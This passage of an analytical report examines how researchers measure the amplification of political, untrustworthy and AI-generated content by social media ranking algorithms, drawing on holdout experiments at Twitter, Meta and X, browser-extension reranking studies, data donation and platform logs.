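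Twitter's software logged a tweet as seen when at least half of it stayed on screen for half a second. The reach of a set of tweets on a given day was the number of people who saw at least one of them. The ranked group was four times as large as the holdout, so the formula was:

amplification = (ranked users reached ÷ (4 × holdout users reached) − 1) × 100%

The team also added small constants to avoid dividing by zero. If a party's tweets reach 6,000 ranked users and 1,000 holdout users, the amplification is 50%, or an amplification ratio of 1.5. An amplification of 0% is a ratio of 1.

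The team applied this to tweets from 3,634 accounts of national legislators in seven countries, between April and mid-August 2020. In six of the seven, the ranking amplified the main right-wing party more than the main left-wing one. The gap was widest in Canada, where amplification was 167% for the Conservatives and 43% for the Liberals. In the United Kingdom, it was 176% for the Conservatives and 112% for Labour. The difference in Germany was not statistically significant. Far-left and far-right parties generally got less amplification than moderate ones.

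Every major party had a positive figure, and some exceeded 200%. That level is harder to interpret than the gaps between parties. The ranked timeline could include tweets from accounts the user didn't follow, such as one a friend had liked, but the chronological timeline left these out. People also tend to spend longer on ranked feeds, and a longer session raises the chance of seeing at least one tweet from any active account.

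### Why parties and politicians gave different answers

When Huszár and colleagues calculated amplification for each politician separately, the link with party was no longer significant. Amplification ranged from below zero to 400%, and a randomly chosen right-wing politician was not significantly more likely to have higher amplification than a randomly chosen left-wing one.

The two results are compatible because audiences overlap. In a hypothetical example, two parties have two politicians each. Every politician reaches 10 people in the chronological group and 20 in an equally large ranked group, so each of the four has a ratio of 2. But the parties differ in how many people see both of their politicians:

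| | Reached, chronological | Reached, ranked | Ratio for the party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party A | 10 + 10 − 8 seen by both = 12 | 20 + 20 − 4 seen by both = 36 | 3 |
| Party B | 10 + 10 − 2 seen by both = 18 | 20 + 20 − 13 seen by both = 27 | 1.5 |

The ranking spreads Party A's politicians across new audiences but shows Party B's to much the same people. Prominent members also count for more in the party's figure, whereas the comparison between individuals weights every politician equally.

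Fifty accounts that post AI-generated images and are run by one person are like the accounts of a party's politicians. A study could find that the ranking does little for the typical account and miss a large increase in the number of people who see at least one of the images. Counting impressions avoids the problem of overlapping audiences because impressions can be added across accounts. In the example, both parties have an impression ratio of 2, provided each person sees each politician once.

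Another drawback of reach is that it can miss amplification when the content is common. Suppose people see 100 posts a day, and AI items make up 5% of the chronological feed and 10% of the ranked one. If the items are distributed at random, 99.4% of chronological users and practically all ranked users will see at least one AI item on a given day. The reach ratio will be about 1.006, although ranked users see twice as many AI items. Twitter's measure suited legislators' tweets, which most people seldom see, but it would fail for content that appears in nearly everyone's feed.

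Huszár and colleagues also measured the amplification of news articles, and the results depended on whether they used AllSides or Ad Fontes Media to rate the sources' political bias. With the AllSides ratings, the ranking amplified partisan sources more than centrist ones, and the right slightly more than the left. With the Ad Fontes ratings, the partisan left had notably low amplification, at 10.5%, and most other differences were small. A holdout with millions of users doesn't prevent this kind of disagreement, which is probably greater among AI detectors than among newspaper ratings.

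A holdout also doesn't explain why the ranking favours something. Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025), in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, looked for an explanation in data that Milli and colleagues (2025) had gathered for *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. The data contained the ranked and chronological feeds of 806 Americans, captured at the same time in February 2023. Right-leaning accounts again gained more from the ranking, but the advantage disappeared once the team controlled for how agitating an account's posts were, whether Elon Musk replied to or retweeted it, and whether it was verified. This correlation doesn't prove that political leaning had no effect on the ranking. A holdout showing that ranking amplified AI-generated posts would be similarly ambiguous, because the accounts behind them may also post more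 often, or write more provocative captions, than others.

### Facebook and Instagram in the 2020 election

Meta let academics run a similar comparison during the 2020 US election. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) assigned some consenting users to chronological feeds for three months and left the others on the default algorithms (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior…?*, *Science*). The study had about 23,000 participants on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram, according to Princeton's School of Public and International Affairs (SPIA, 2023).

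People on chronological feeds spent much less time on both platforms. They also saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook they saw less uncivil content and more content from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. Their political attitudes, as measured in surveys, didn't change significantly.

Facebook's ranking reduced the share of untrustworthy content, which critics had accused it of promoting. Such content made up a 40.9% smaller share of the algorithmic feed than of the chronological feed, an amplification ratio of 0.59. Equivalently, its share of the chronological feed was about 69% higher.

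Replacing the whole ranking changes everything in the feed at once. *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (2026) describes a narrower experiment from the same election, which kept the ranking but cut consenting users' exposure to untrustworthy sources in their feeds by about 70% on both platforms. Average users had seen little of this content, and a small minority had seen most of it. A platform could use this design to measure the effect of a rule against AI-generated videos, but not whether its existing ranking amplifies them. If exposure to these videos is equally concentrated, the average effect would also hide what happens to the people who see the most.

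### The dispute over the emergency measures

Guess and colleagues ran their experiment from 24 September to 23 December 2020. During that period, Meta made 63 temporary changes to Facebook's news feed, known as "break-glass" measures, to limit false claims about voter fraud. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out that Guess and colleagues had not reported these changes, although the changes altered the control algorithm. Readers could easily have concluded that Facebook's everyday ranking reduces misinformation, when the study had measured the ranking under emergency settings.

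To estimate how much this mattered, Bagchi and colleagues used a separate Meta dataset on how often Facebook users viewed links to news sites. They classified more than a thousand news sources using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that scores outlets for factual accuracy. From election day, 3 November 2020, to 8 March 2021, the fraction of news views that went to untrustworthy sources was about 24% lower than in the months before and after. Ratings from a different company, NewsGuard, gave similar results.

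Bagchi and colleagues conclude that a considerable part of the 40.9% difference may be due to the emergency measures, but they list several reasons for caution. Guess and colleagues defined untrustworthy content differently, by whether the account behind a post had two or more reports against it. The dates of the experiment and of the drop don't match exactly. A surge of false claims about the election may also have affected the size of the drop.

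We can roughly estimate how large that part could be. If the measures cut the untrustworthy share by 24% throughout the experiment and had no effect on chronological feeds, the everyday algorithm would have had a ratio of 0.59 ÷ 0.76, or about 0.78. But only 51 of the experiment's 91 days fell on or after election day, and allowing for that gives about 0.68. On these assumptions, the everyday ranking still showed 22% to 32% less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed, instead of 41% less. The calculation treats two different definitions of "untrustworthy" as the same, so it is a better guide to the likely direction of the difference than to its exact size.

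*Science* published the criticism in 2024 with a reply from Guess and colleagues and an editorial by its editor-in-chief, H. Holden Thorp, as Courthouse News reported. Guess and colleagues had acknowledged in their paper that a different ranking system might have given different results. Michael Wagner, the independent observer of the original project, told Thorp that Facebook had publicly disclosed the changes but that the researchers had not discussed them much. In the editorial, titled "Context matters in social media", Thorp accepted that the emergency measures might have influenced the paper's conclusions, according to the Wall Street Journal report excerpted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*.

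Meta's role made the omission more awkward. The company funded the study and supplied 12 of its 29 authors, though University College Dublin, where one of the critics works, noted that Meta had no right to approve the paper before publication. Bagchi and colleagues warn that a company could change its algorithm to look better while researchers are studying it. Nothing suggests that Meta took the emergency measures for that reason.

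The experiment remains a sound comparison between a chronological feed and the algorithm Facebook was running that autumn. The critics are right that it is weaker evidence about Facebook's algorithm at other times. Guess and colleagues preregistered their experiment, publishing their plans in advance, as researchers often do. Platforms don't do the same for changes to their rankings, and the public still doesn't know exactly when most of the 63 changes took effect or what each one did.

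A holdout measuring the amplification of AI-generated content would have the same problem, because platforms change their rules on such content so often. If Snap had been running one on Spotlight in July 2026, when the company stopped recommending wholly AI-generated videos, the average for the year would have combined results from two very different rankings. A dated log of every relevant change would let researchers calculate a separate amplification ratio for each period.

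### Switching X's feed on and off

Everyone in the Meta experiment had used ranked feeds beforehand, so it could measure only the effect of turning ranking off. Gauthier and colleagues also measured the effect of turning it on. In the summer of 2023, X let users choose between the ranked For You feed and a chronological Following feed, so the team could run its experiment without X's help. The team randomly assigned users to one of the feeds, regardless of which they had used before, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who finished, about 85% said they had mostly or always kept to their assigned feed.

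Some participants also installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each of their feeds. The percentage changes in the table compare each person's own feeds, so they differ slightly from changes calculated from the average shares.

| Type of post | Chronological feed | Ranked feed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 14.6% | 17.1% | +19.9% |
| Liberal | 32.0% | 33.0% | +3.1% |
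| From news organisations | 26.7% | 11.3% | −58.1% |
| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% | +27.4% |
| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% | +21.5% |

Posts in the ranked feed had also attracted far more likes, 13,212 on average against 2,781.

Switching the algorithm on made people use X more and moved their views on current political issues in a conservative direction, by about 0.12 standard deviations on a combined index. Switching it off had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues think whom people followed explains much of this difference. Participants who moved from the chronological feed to the ranked one started following more conservative activists. Those who moved the other way kept following the same accounts and seeing their posts.

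The team then checked what a chronological feed would contain for each participant at the end of the study. Some people who started on the chronological feed had spent seven weeks on the ranked feed instead. This raised the share of posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feed by 9 percentage points, or 60%, compared with people who stayed on the chronological feed throughout. The two groups showed no such difference before the experiment. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 15.5 points, because few participants ran the extension.

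This is evidence from real users that past ranking affects the chronological baseline, as Lum and Lazovich showed in their simulation. An increase of 9 points, or 60%, implies a rise from about 15% to 24%. Suppose that conservative accounts made up 30% of the ranked feed (an invented figure). The amplification ratio would be 2 if the baseline were the chronological feeds of people new to ranking, but 1.25 if it were the chronological feeds of the same kind of people seven weeks later. The ranking would be the same, but the second ratio would be lower because much of the ranking's effect would already be in the baseline.

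The asymmetry may have other causes. Participants had chosen their original feeds, and people who choose a chronological feed may react differently to new content. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the two groups to match in age, education and other characteristics, and the asymmetry remained, but they couldn't adjust for traits they hadn't measured, such as a desire for control.

The users whom Meta switched to chronological feeds had lists of friends and pages that years of ranking had influenced. Twitter's holdout avoided much of this problem because its members had never had a ranked timeline. To measure how much ranking has contributed to a user's exposure to AI-generated content over the years, a platform would need a holdout like Twitter's. A holdout of long-standing users would show what happens if the platform switches ranking off today.

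### Users in different groups affect one another

Ranked feeds affect even people who have never had one. An AI-generated picture may spread through ranked feeds until a friend of someone in the holdout group reposts it, and it then appears in that person's chronological timeline. Statisticians call this interference, because the treatment of one group alters the outcome for the other.

Suppose the picture would reach 100 members of the holdout if nobody on the platform had a ranked feed. Reposts by ranked users raise that to 160, and the picture reaches 240 people in an equally large ranked group. The measured ratio is 1.5, but the true ratio, compared with a platform without ranking, is 2.4. If ranked feeds instead suppress the picture, fewer people repost it, so the holdout also sees less of it and the suppression looks milder than it is. Huszár and colleagues expected interference to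 shrink the differences between their groups, so they thought their figures probably understated the effects of ranking.

*Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) argues that randomised trials rest on assumptions that social media can easily violate, especially when the question is about a whole society. It recommends combining trials with observational evidence, as climate scientists and epidemiologists do. A holdout can provide good evidence of what AI-generated content one user would see after leaving the ranked feed, but much weaker evidence of what the platform would look like if nobody had a ranked feed.

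A holdout also tests only one part of the platform. Twitter left search, account suggestions and moderation running for its holdout group, and Lum and Lazovich count all of these as part of the algorithm. Huszár and colleagues say it would be wrong to describe the group as receiving no algorithmic recommendations. If Twitter's "Who to follow" feature had favoured accounts that post AI images, users in both groups would have followed more of them, and the experiment would not have detected the feature's effect. It would also have missed the effect of a spam filter that removed the images before they reached either timeline.

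Creators also respond to ranking. Milli and colleagues observe that the Meta experiment could not capture how ranking changes what people choose to post. A 1% holdout barely changes creators' income, so the holdout feed consists of content made for the ranked feed. If ranking makes mass-produced AI videos profitable, its influence on creators could be its largest effect on how many of these videos people see, and an ordinary holdout would miss it entirely.

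### Experiments that retrain the system

Ranking models learn from what users do, so an experiment that changes what people watch can also change the model. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a case on a Chinese short-video platform with more than 400 million daily users. In spring 2022, the platform asked 28 celebrities to record short videos telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. For a random 10% of users, it raised the ranking score of these videos between 1 and 5 a.m. until one appeared in the user's feed. The study followed 200,000 users, half from the treatment group.

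Late-night use rose by 14.75% in the treatment group during the campaign week, and total use rose by 2.18%. These averages cover the whole group, although only 18.5% of its members received a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the control group. Luo and colleagues estimate that late-night use rose by 93% among people who received a reminder because of the experiment. People who never opened the app at night showed no effect. Eight weeks after the campaign ended, late-night use was still 3.6% higher in the treatment group.

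An average user on this platform gets about 400 recommendations a day, so one extra video is a tiny change. Luo and colleagues think it worked because the recommender had been showing some people too little celebrity content to detect that they liked it. The reminders prompted reactions from these viewers, and the system then showed them more related entertainment. Games' share of recommendations rose by about 4% and books' share fell by about 2.4%, and both changes lasted after the campaign.

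This explanation fits the persistence better than novelty does, because the reminders had ended. Other results fit it less well. Celebrity entertainment, the category that the system had supposedly undersupplied, gained only 1.5% during the campaign and 0.6% afterwards, much less than games. Viewers also became more likely to watch what the system recommended in almost every category, either because the recommender made better choices or because the viewers changed.

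A platform that temporarily hid AI-generated videos from a test group would have the same problem. Its model would get no data on how those users respond to such videos, and might keep recommending fewer of them after the test, even to people who liked them. Temporarily boosting the videos could likewise cause a lasting increase. After either test, the platform could not assume that the feed had returned to normal, or that a second experiment on the same users would start from a clean baseline.

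The groups can also influence each other if one model learns from both, because what the test group watches then affects recommendations to the control group. Twitter partly avoided this by excluding the holdout's data when it trained its ranking models. But it regularly tested the models on holdout users and used the differences between the groups to improve the ranking, so the experiment partly shaped the system it was studying.

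### Results from one platform may not apply to another

The experiments on Twitter, Facebook and X took place on platforms where people follow accounts or friends. In *Platform architecture determines whether recommendation algorithms can shape information quality*, Saeed, Broniatowski and colleagues (2026) simulated four types of platform with the same kinds of users and posts, and compared a chronological feed with one ranked by popularity on each. On a platform built like Reddit, where users see only the communities they join, the choice of feed made no detectable difference. On platforms built like Facebook and Twitter, ranking cut the share of posts that at least one user saw from 8.8% to 5.0% and from 7.5% to 3.5%, respectively.

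On a simulated platform built like TikTok, where any post can reach anyone, the share fell from 16.9% to 0.2%. A few early posts got nearly all the attention, and their quality varied randomly between runs. The simulation probably exaggerates the drop, because real TikTok feeds are personalised, which should spread attention more widely than a single popularity ranking does. But if luck plays a large part in which videos become popular, a single holdout on TikTok could show strong amplification of AI videos one month and none the next, depending on whether something like the red-haired cat happened to take off.

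### A holdout for AI-generated content

None of these experiments measured AI-generated content, nor did any holdout reported in the studies discussed so far. Twitter and Meta collected their data in 2020, before image and video generators were in wide use. Platforms test many feed changes on some of their users, so they may well have unpublished results on AI-generated content.

A useful experiment would need more than one comparison group, because a chronological feed answers only some of the questions. On a platform such as Instagram, where people follow accounts but also get recommendations from strangers, the groups could be:

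| Group | Feed | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | current ranking | the exposure to explain |
| Chronological | followed accounts only, newest first | what ranking and recommendations add for a user |
| Lottery | current ranking, but one place in 50 goes to a random public upload | how viewers respond to items that the ranking didn't pick |
| Reduced | current ranking, with the scores of AI-generated items halved | what a rule against such items would do |

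With the lottery group, the platform could test whether the ranking model itself favours AI-generated footage, which outside auditors can't do, and users would lose little. It could compare the model's predictions with what viewers do when a video appears by chance. Suppose that viewers finish 30% of the AI videos and 40% of the filmed ones in the lottery places, while the model had predicted 38% and 40%. The model would then be overestimating the completion rate of AI videos by 8 percentage points, and would give them more impressions than viewers' behaviour justifies. If the predictions were right for both kinds, any extra exposure for AI videos would come from viewers' habits or from how the platform weights them.

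Each group should include new accounts, which the platform assigns at sign-up, and existing accounts. The new accounts would show how exposure to AI content develops without a history of ranking, and the existing accounts would show what happens when a feed changes. The platform should train a separate copy of the ranking model on each group's data, keep the groups in place for at least six months, and keep measuring for some time after the experiment ends. It should report the count and the share of AI impressions, and have people check a sample of items from every group without knowing which group an item came from.

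A platform could measure the effect precisely by assigning individual users. Suppose the AI share of a feed varies between users with a standard deviation of 11 percentage points. On a platform with 400 million users, a group of 1% would be 4 million people, and by the formula used for test accounts, the experiment could detect a difference of about 0.02 points. But the groups would still interfere with each other, and creators would hardly react.

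To include those effects, the platform would have to assign whole regions, so that most of a user's friends and much of a local creator's audience had the same kind of feed. With 20 regions in each group and a standard deviation of 2 points between regions, the smallest difference the experiment could reliably detect would be about 1.8 points, some 80 times larger than with individual assignment. Switching each region back and forth would normally improve the precision, but the accounts people had followed and the habits the model had learned would carry over between periods. A platform could run the regional and individual experiments at once. If the regional one gave a much larger ratio, the difference would be a rough estimate of how much reposts and creators' responses add to the effect of ranking.

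## Experiments with users that need no platform cooperation

Researchers cannot move millions of people to a different ranking without the platform, but they can ask volunteers for access to their feeds. A volunteer's feed reflects years of follows and viewing, which a new test account lacks. Volunteers can also say which posts they wanted to see, and researchers can try using those answers as a baseline.

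### Asking people about their own feeds

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, by Milli and colleagues, describes a February 2023 experiment with 806 Americans who used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. Each participant installed a browser extension, a small program that can read and change web pages, which collected the first ten tweets in their ranked timeline while an overlay hid the page. At the same time, the team fetched the ten latest tweets from the accounts that person followed, leaving out advertisements and private tweets.

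Each participant then judged about 20 tweets from the two timelines, shuffled together. For each tweet, they reported which emotions its author expressed and which they felt themselves. If they considered a tweet political, they also rated its leaning and said whether it attacked the other side. Finally, they said whether they wanted to see similar tweets, answering "yes", "no" or "indifferent".

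The team built a third timeline from those last answers. It scored a yes as 1, indifference as 0 and a no as −1, took each person's ten highest-scoring tweets, and broke ties at random. The table shows how the ranked timeline differed from the chronological one, in standard deviations.

| Measure | Ranked compared with chronological |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
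| Hostility to the other side | +0.24 |
| Reader's own anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's own happiness | +0.12 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Reader wants such tweets (political tweets) | −0.18 |

Participants wanted the ranked tweets only slightly more than the chronological ones, and they wanted the ranked political tweets less than the chronological ones. Yet Twitter's own tests had found that ranking made people spend more time on the platform.

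The stated-preference timeline was less angry and less partisan than the ranked one. It was less partisan almost entirely because it showed fewer tweets from the other side, and attacks on the other side were about as common in both timelines. When the team broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, hostile tweets became much rarer and people did not see more tweets from their own side.

The stated-preference timeline has a serious weakness as a baseline for AI-generated posts. If a user is indifferent to all ten ranked and ten chronological posts, the timeline will be a random half of them, and its AI share will, on average, be midway between those of the two feeds. Suppose that three of the ranked posts and one of the chronological posts are AI-generated. The timeline will then have two AI posts on average, so the ranked feed will have 1.5 times the baseline's AI share, although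 the user expressed no preference. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that 20 tweets is a small pool compared with what a platform can choose from.

Ten posts per person is also very few when the content is rare. If 5% of ranked posts were AI-generated, about 60% of users would have none in their first ten, so researchers would have to combine data from many users to calculate a ratio. In this study, 53% of participants were aged 18 to 34, compared with 33% of Twitter users in a 2020 national survey, and younger people may feel differently about AI content.

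### Reordering a feed in the browser

Ratings can't show how people behave when their feed changes. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) studied this by reordering real feeds on X as people scrolled (*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*). *Science* published the experiment in 2025.

Beckwith's *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X's feed can alter political attitudes* compares their extension to an ad blocker. When a participant opened the For You feed, the extension intercepted the posts before they appeared and sent them to the team's server. A classifier picked out the political posts, and a language model checked each one for eight signs of hostility to the other party or to democracy, such as support for undemocratic practices. A post with at least four signs counted as hostile. The server then reordered the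 feed and sent it back. This added about three seconds to the feed's first load in every group, and only 1.9% of participants mentioned the delay afterwards.

The experiment ran in summer 2024 and lasted ten days for each person, with feeds left unchanged for the first three. Of the 1,256 people who finished, 727 were in a test that pushed hostile posts far down the feed and 529 were in a test that added more of them. About half of the people in each test kept their normal feed as a control group. Before the changes, hostile posts made up 10.6% of what people saw. Compared with the control groups, exposure to hostile posts fell by 91.2% in the first test and rose by 23.1% in the second.

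Afterwards, participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 to 100. The group that saw fewer hostile posts was 2.11 points warmer than its control group, with a 95% interval of 0.15 to 4.06, and the group that saw more was 2.48 points colder. Both intervals nearly include zero, but two effects of similar size in opposite directions are more convincing than either alone. Time on X, likes and reposts didn't change significantly.

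Researchers could replace the hostility classifier with an AI detector and measure what people do when AI-generated posts move down the feed. Like Meta's experiment with untrustworthy sources, though, this would test a rule rather than the existing ranking. Researchers could also show one group the feed in X's order and another group the same posts in random order, but this would miss any amplification of AI content that comes from X's choice of posts.

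Suppose that X sends a user 35 posts, seven of them AI-generated, and the user reads the first ten. A random order would put two AI-generated posts in the first ten on average, so if X's order puts four there, it doubles their exposure. If only 5% of all the posts X could have chosen were AI-generated, X had already multiplied the AI share by four when it chose the 35. The full amplification relative to a random draw from all those posts would be eightfold, but an experiment that only compares orderings of the 35 would find a factor of two.

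In *Reranking Social Media Feeds*, a guide for other teams, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) explain that the extension can easily move posts down because it already has them, but it needs to find rare posts before it can move them up. The X experiment did this by borrowing hostile posts from other participants' feeds. The guide also warns that X's model may learn from the changed feed, as the Chinese platform's recommender did after the bedtime reminders.

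### Why phones are harder

On a computer, users can view the feed in a browser and install an extension that changes the page. On a phone, people mostly use the platform's own app. Modifying that app may break the platform's terms of service, and app stores don't allow altered copies of major social media apps. Apps can also use certificate pinning, which means they connect only to servers with certificates specified in advance, so software placed between the app and the server can't read or change the feed.

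Piccardi and colleagues suggest building a separate app that loads the mobile version of the website and reorders posts there. Android users can install such an app from a file. Apple's rules are much stricter, and its reviewers may reject even a test version. *Alexandria* (2025), which presents a tool for reranking feeds by values that users choose, notes that platforms like Bluesky and Mastodon are easier to study on phones because their servers allow custom ranking.

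Requiring a supported browser on a computer affects who takes part and how large the effects look. On one of the two recruitment sites for Piccardi and colleagues' X experiment, 4,293 people started the screening but only 1,753 got the extension working, mainly because the others were on phones or unsupported browsers. Participants may also scroll on their phones, where the extension doesn't work. If someone does 20% of their scrolling on a computer and the extension hides 91% of AI videos there, their total exposure falls by only about 18%. This problem is worse for AI content than for political posts, since short AI videos spread mostly on apps made for phones.

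### Donated histories

Data donation covers phones better. Users ask a platform for a copy of their own records, as Mosnar and colleagues did for their test accounts, and pass it to researchers. TikTok's copies often lack likes and follows, but a count of AI videos needs only the watch history. Other donors let an extension record their feeds. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) collected 196 million items this way over six months from people who used Facebook, Reddit and X on computers.

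A donated history shows what a real person saw under the platform's ranking, but it contains no baseline. Researchers can compare its share of AI-generated content with that of a random sample of uploads from the same weeks. If a platform changes a rule, as Snap did in July 2026, they can also compare the same donors' histories before and after. This second comparison is stronger because the people stay the same, but anything else that changed that month will also affect the result.

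Watch histories also become less reliable with age, because they typically list links, and researchers can't open a link to judge whether a video is AI-generated once the platform has deleted it. Suppose a donor saw 1,000 videos last spring, 200 of them AI-generated, and the platform has since deleted 60 of the AI videos and 80 of the others. The remaining 860 include 140 AI videos, or 16%. If the true share this month is still 20%, the AI share will seem to have risen by almost a quarter. Researchers can avoid this by collecting histories every week or two and saving the videos promptly.

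*Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* lists the general drawbacks of studying real people: recruitment is expensive, researchers can't choose every type of user they need, and they can't fully observe what volunteers saw and believed beforehand. In studies of AI content, people who are already annoyed by it may also be the most willing to donate data.

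### Wanting AI content with and without a label

Any baseline that depends on what users want has to specify whether users know an item is AI-generated when they judge it. People who dislike distorted hands and nonsensical plots can judge a video without knowing how it was made, but people who object to AI because it takes work from artists, or because they feel deceived, can act on that objection only if they know the video is AI-generated. The Reddit users Li and Banks studied included both types of critic, and some defended good AI content against the "slop" label.

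Researchers can separate these motives by randomly assigning people to see the same videos with or without accurate labels. Adding false labels to some videos would also show how much the word "AI" alone changes a rating, although researchers would need to tell participants about the false labels afterwards.

In a hypothetical example, a researcher shows people 40 AI-generated videos and 60 filmed ones. Viewers want 45% of the filmed videos regardless of labeling. They want 50% of the AI videos when these are unlabeled, but only 30% when they are labeled. The last column compares a ranked feed that is 40% AI with the AI share of the videos people wanted.

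| Labels | AI videos wanted | Filmed videos wanted | AI share of wanted videos | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 27 | 42.6% | 0.94 |
| On a third of AI videos | 17.3 | 27 | 39.1% | 1.02 |
| On all AI videos | 12 | 27 | 30.8% | 1.30 |

The same feed slightly underserves AI content if people judge it blind, and amplifies it by 30% if they know which videos are AI-generated. The middle row is close to current conditions, since Indicator found in 2025 that platforms correctly labelled about a third of its AI test posts. On these assumptions, a survey of people using today's feeds would give a result much closer to the blind one than to the fully labelled one, because viewers believe most AI videos were filmed. I think the fully labelled row is the better baseline for complaints that content is AI-generated, and the blind row is better for complaints about its quality.

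Neither experiment described above tested AI labels, but researchers could use the same tools to test them in real feeds. An extension can add or hide labels on posts, and Piccardi and colleagues placed short surveys between posts. A similar extension could show AI labels to half of the participants and ask all of them "Do you want to see more videos like this?" after both AI and filmed videos.

### Controls that users set

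A setting for AI content, such as TikTok's slider or Pinterest's filter, records a user's preference without a survey. TikTok's slider is one of its topic controls, which have five levels (two for less, two for more, and a default), according to TechSpot. In March, TikTok (2026) still described the slider as a test.

A slider gives a baseline if someone measures the AI share of the feed at each level. The amplification ratio is the AI share at the default level divided by the average AI share at the levels people choose. The figures below are invented and assume that a platform has asked a random sample of users to pick a level.

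| Level | AI share of the feed | Users who pick it |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 6% | 40% |
| Lower | 10% | 20% |
| Default | 18% | 25% |
| Higher | 28% | 10% |
| Highest | 40% | 5% |

The levels people chose average 13.7% AI content, so the default feed has 1.31 times as much as they chose. The platform has to ask everyone in the sample to choose, because few people open settings on their own. If only 5% of users moved the slider and all of them picked the lowest level, the average would be 17.4% and the ratio 1.03, and it would look as if nearly everyone was happy with the default.

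The ratio also depends on how well the slider works. Suppose the two lower levels cut the AI share only to 15% and 16%. The same choices would give an average of 18.5% and a ratio of 0.97. A platform with a weak slider would therefore seem to show people less AI content than they want.

An auditor who tests the slider on cloned accounts should identify AI videos independently of the platform's labels. If the slider hides only labelled videos and the auditor counts only labelled videos, the slider will seem to work perfectly while unlabelled AI videos keep appearing.

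The test should also run for weeks, because the effect of a user's feedback can fade. Ars Technica's *TikTok users don't have as much agency over their FYPs* reports that a group of computer scientists, including Piotr Sapiezynski, tested feedback on TikTok. Telling TikTok that a video was unwelcome had an effect, but the feed gradually reverted unless the user kept repeating the feedback. An AI slider's effect may last longer because the slider is a stored setting, but a one-day test couldn't show whether it does.

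*Compass* (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026) tested a browser extension for YouTube Shorts that keeps acting on users' preferences after they set them. Users write down what they want to see more of or avoid, and some chose to avoid AI-generated videos. The extension removes videos that match the avoid list before they appear. To show users more of what they want, it searches for suitable videos and plays and likes some in a background tab, so that YouTube recommends more of them. It also sometimes inserts a video directly into the feed.

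Fifteen people used the extension for up to five half-hour sessions over ten days. Eight had the full version, and the other seven had a version that they needed to adjust themselves from a separate page. Videos that matched people's "see more" lists made up 49.3% of the feed with the full version and 20.3% with the other. The group of seven refined their preferences only once between them, and one of them forgot that the extension existed.

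The two versions didn't differ significantly in how much avoided content people saw. Both versions filtered the avoid list, so this result doesn't show whether filtering AI videos works. Testing that would need a third group without a filter. Compass also judges a video from its title, description and three still images, which is probably enough to recognise a cooking video but not to identify a realistic AI clip.

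### Is watching the same as wanting?

Platforms can answer complaints about AI videos by pointing out that people watch them. Li and Banks describe how Facebook's algorithm treats likes and shares of AI content as signs of interest and shows those users more of it. On the platforms' view, predicted engagement is already a baseline for what users want, so a feed that follows it cannot amplify anything against their wishes.

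The platforms' view has some support. People in the 2023 Twitter study did want the ranked tweets slightly more than the chronological ones, so a system trained on clicks and viewing time learned something about their tastes. Survey answers are also imperfect, because people can say "no" without giving anything up, and some may give the answer that reflects well on them. *Alexandria* raises the possibility that users who can rank their feeds by chosen values will eventually go back to engagement ranking, which would be strong evidence for the platforms' view.

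But the political tweets in the same study show that the two can diverge, and the figures from Compass suggest that this also happens outside politics. Among the seven people with the simpler version, videos that matched their "see more" lists made up 20.3% of the feed and 21.0% of watching time. On average, they watched these videos barely longer than the others. With the full version, the figures were 49.3% and 58.7%, which means people watched the matching videos for nearly one and a half times as long as the others. The groups were tiny, and people surely liked many videos that weren't on their lists. Still, in an ordinary Shorts feed, watching time barely indicated which videos people had asked for.

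In the largest of these experiments, Stray, Baker and colleagues randomly assigned 9,386 people across Facebook, Reddit and X to a normal feed or one of five rankings designed to reduce hostility or add news. Averaged over the five rankings, daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit but rose by 0.32 minutes on X, so X's own ranking evidently didn't maximise even the time people spent there. Participants reported a slightly worse experience (by 0.038 standard deviations), mostly in the groups that received added news or posts that challenged stereotypes. Without asking users, researchers can't assume that a ranking they think is good for people is closer to what users want than one based on clicks.

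For AI videos, the useful experiment would measure whether a person finishes a video and whether that same person wants more like it. Suppose viewers finish half of the AI videos and half of the filmed ones, and say they want more like 60% of the AI videos they finished and 85% of the filmed ones. Ranking by completion would score the two kinds equally, while ranking by whether viewers both finished a video and wanted more like it would score the AI videos about 30% lower. The difference in AI content between the feeds these two rankings produce would measure how much of it people see because they watch things they would rather not have been shown.

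## What platform logs show about AI-generated video

A platform's logs record every video shown to every user, while a browser extension can record what a few thousand volunteers see. Shi and colleagues used logs from a Chinese platform with more than 400 million daily users to compare AI-generated with human-made videos. They don't name the platform, but four of the ten authors work at Kuaishou, and they cite Kuaishou's financial results for figures about it. Their study is probably the most direct measurement so far of how many impressions AI video gets.

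### One channel and one AI tool

The videos come from the platform's Local Life channel. "Local life" is the usual Chinese term for restaurants, shops and other nearby services, so many of the videos were probably promotions for businesses. In early 2024 the platform gave the channel's creators its own AI tool for making videos. From June 2024 to May 2025, about 35% of active creators used it, and its output made up about 30% of uploads. The tool embeds a label in each video's metadata, and the team treated videos with the label as AI-generated and the rest as human-made. They counted only showings in the main feed, where the ranking algorithm determines what appears.

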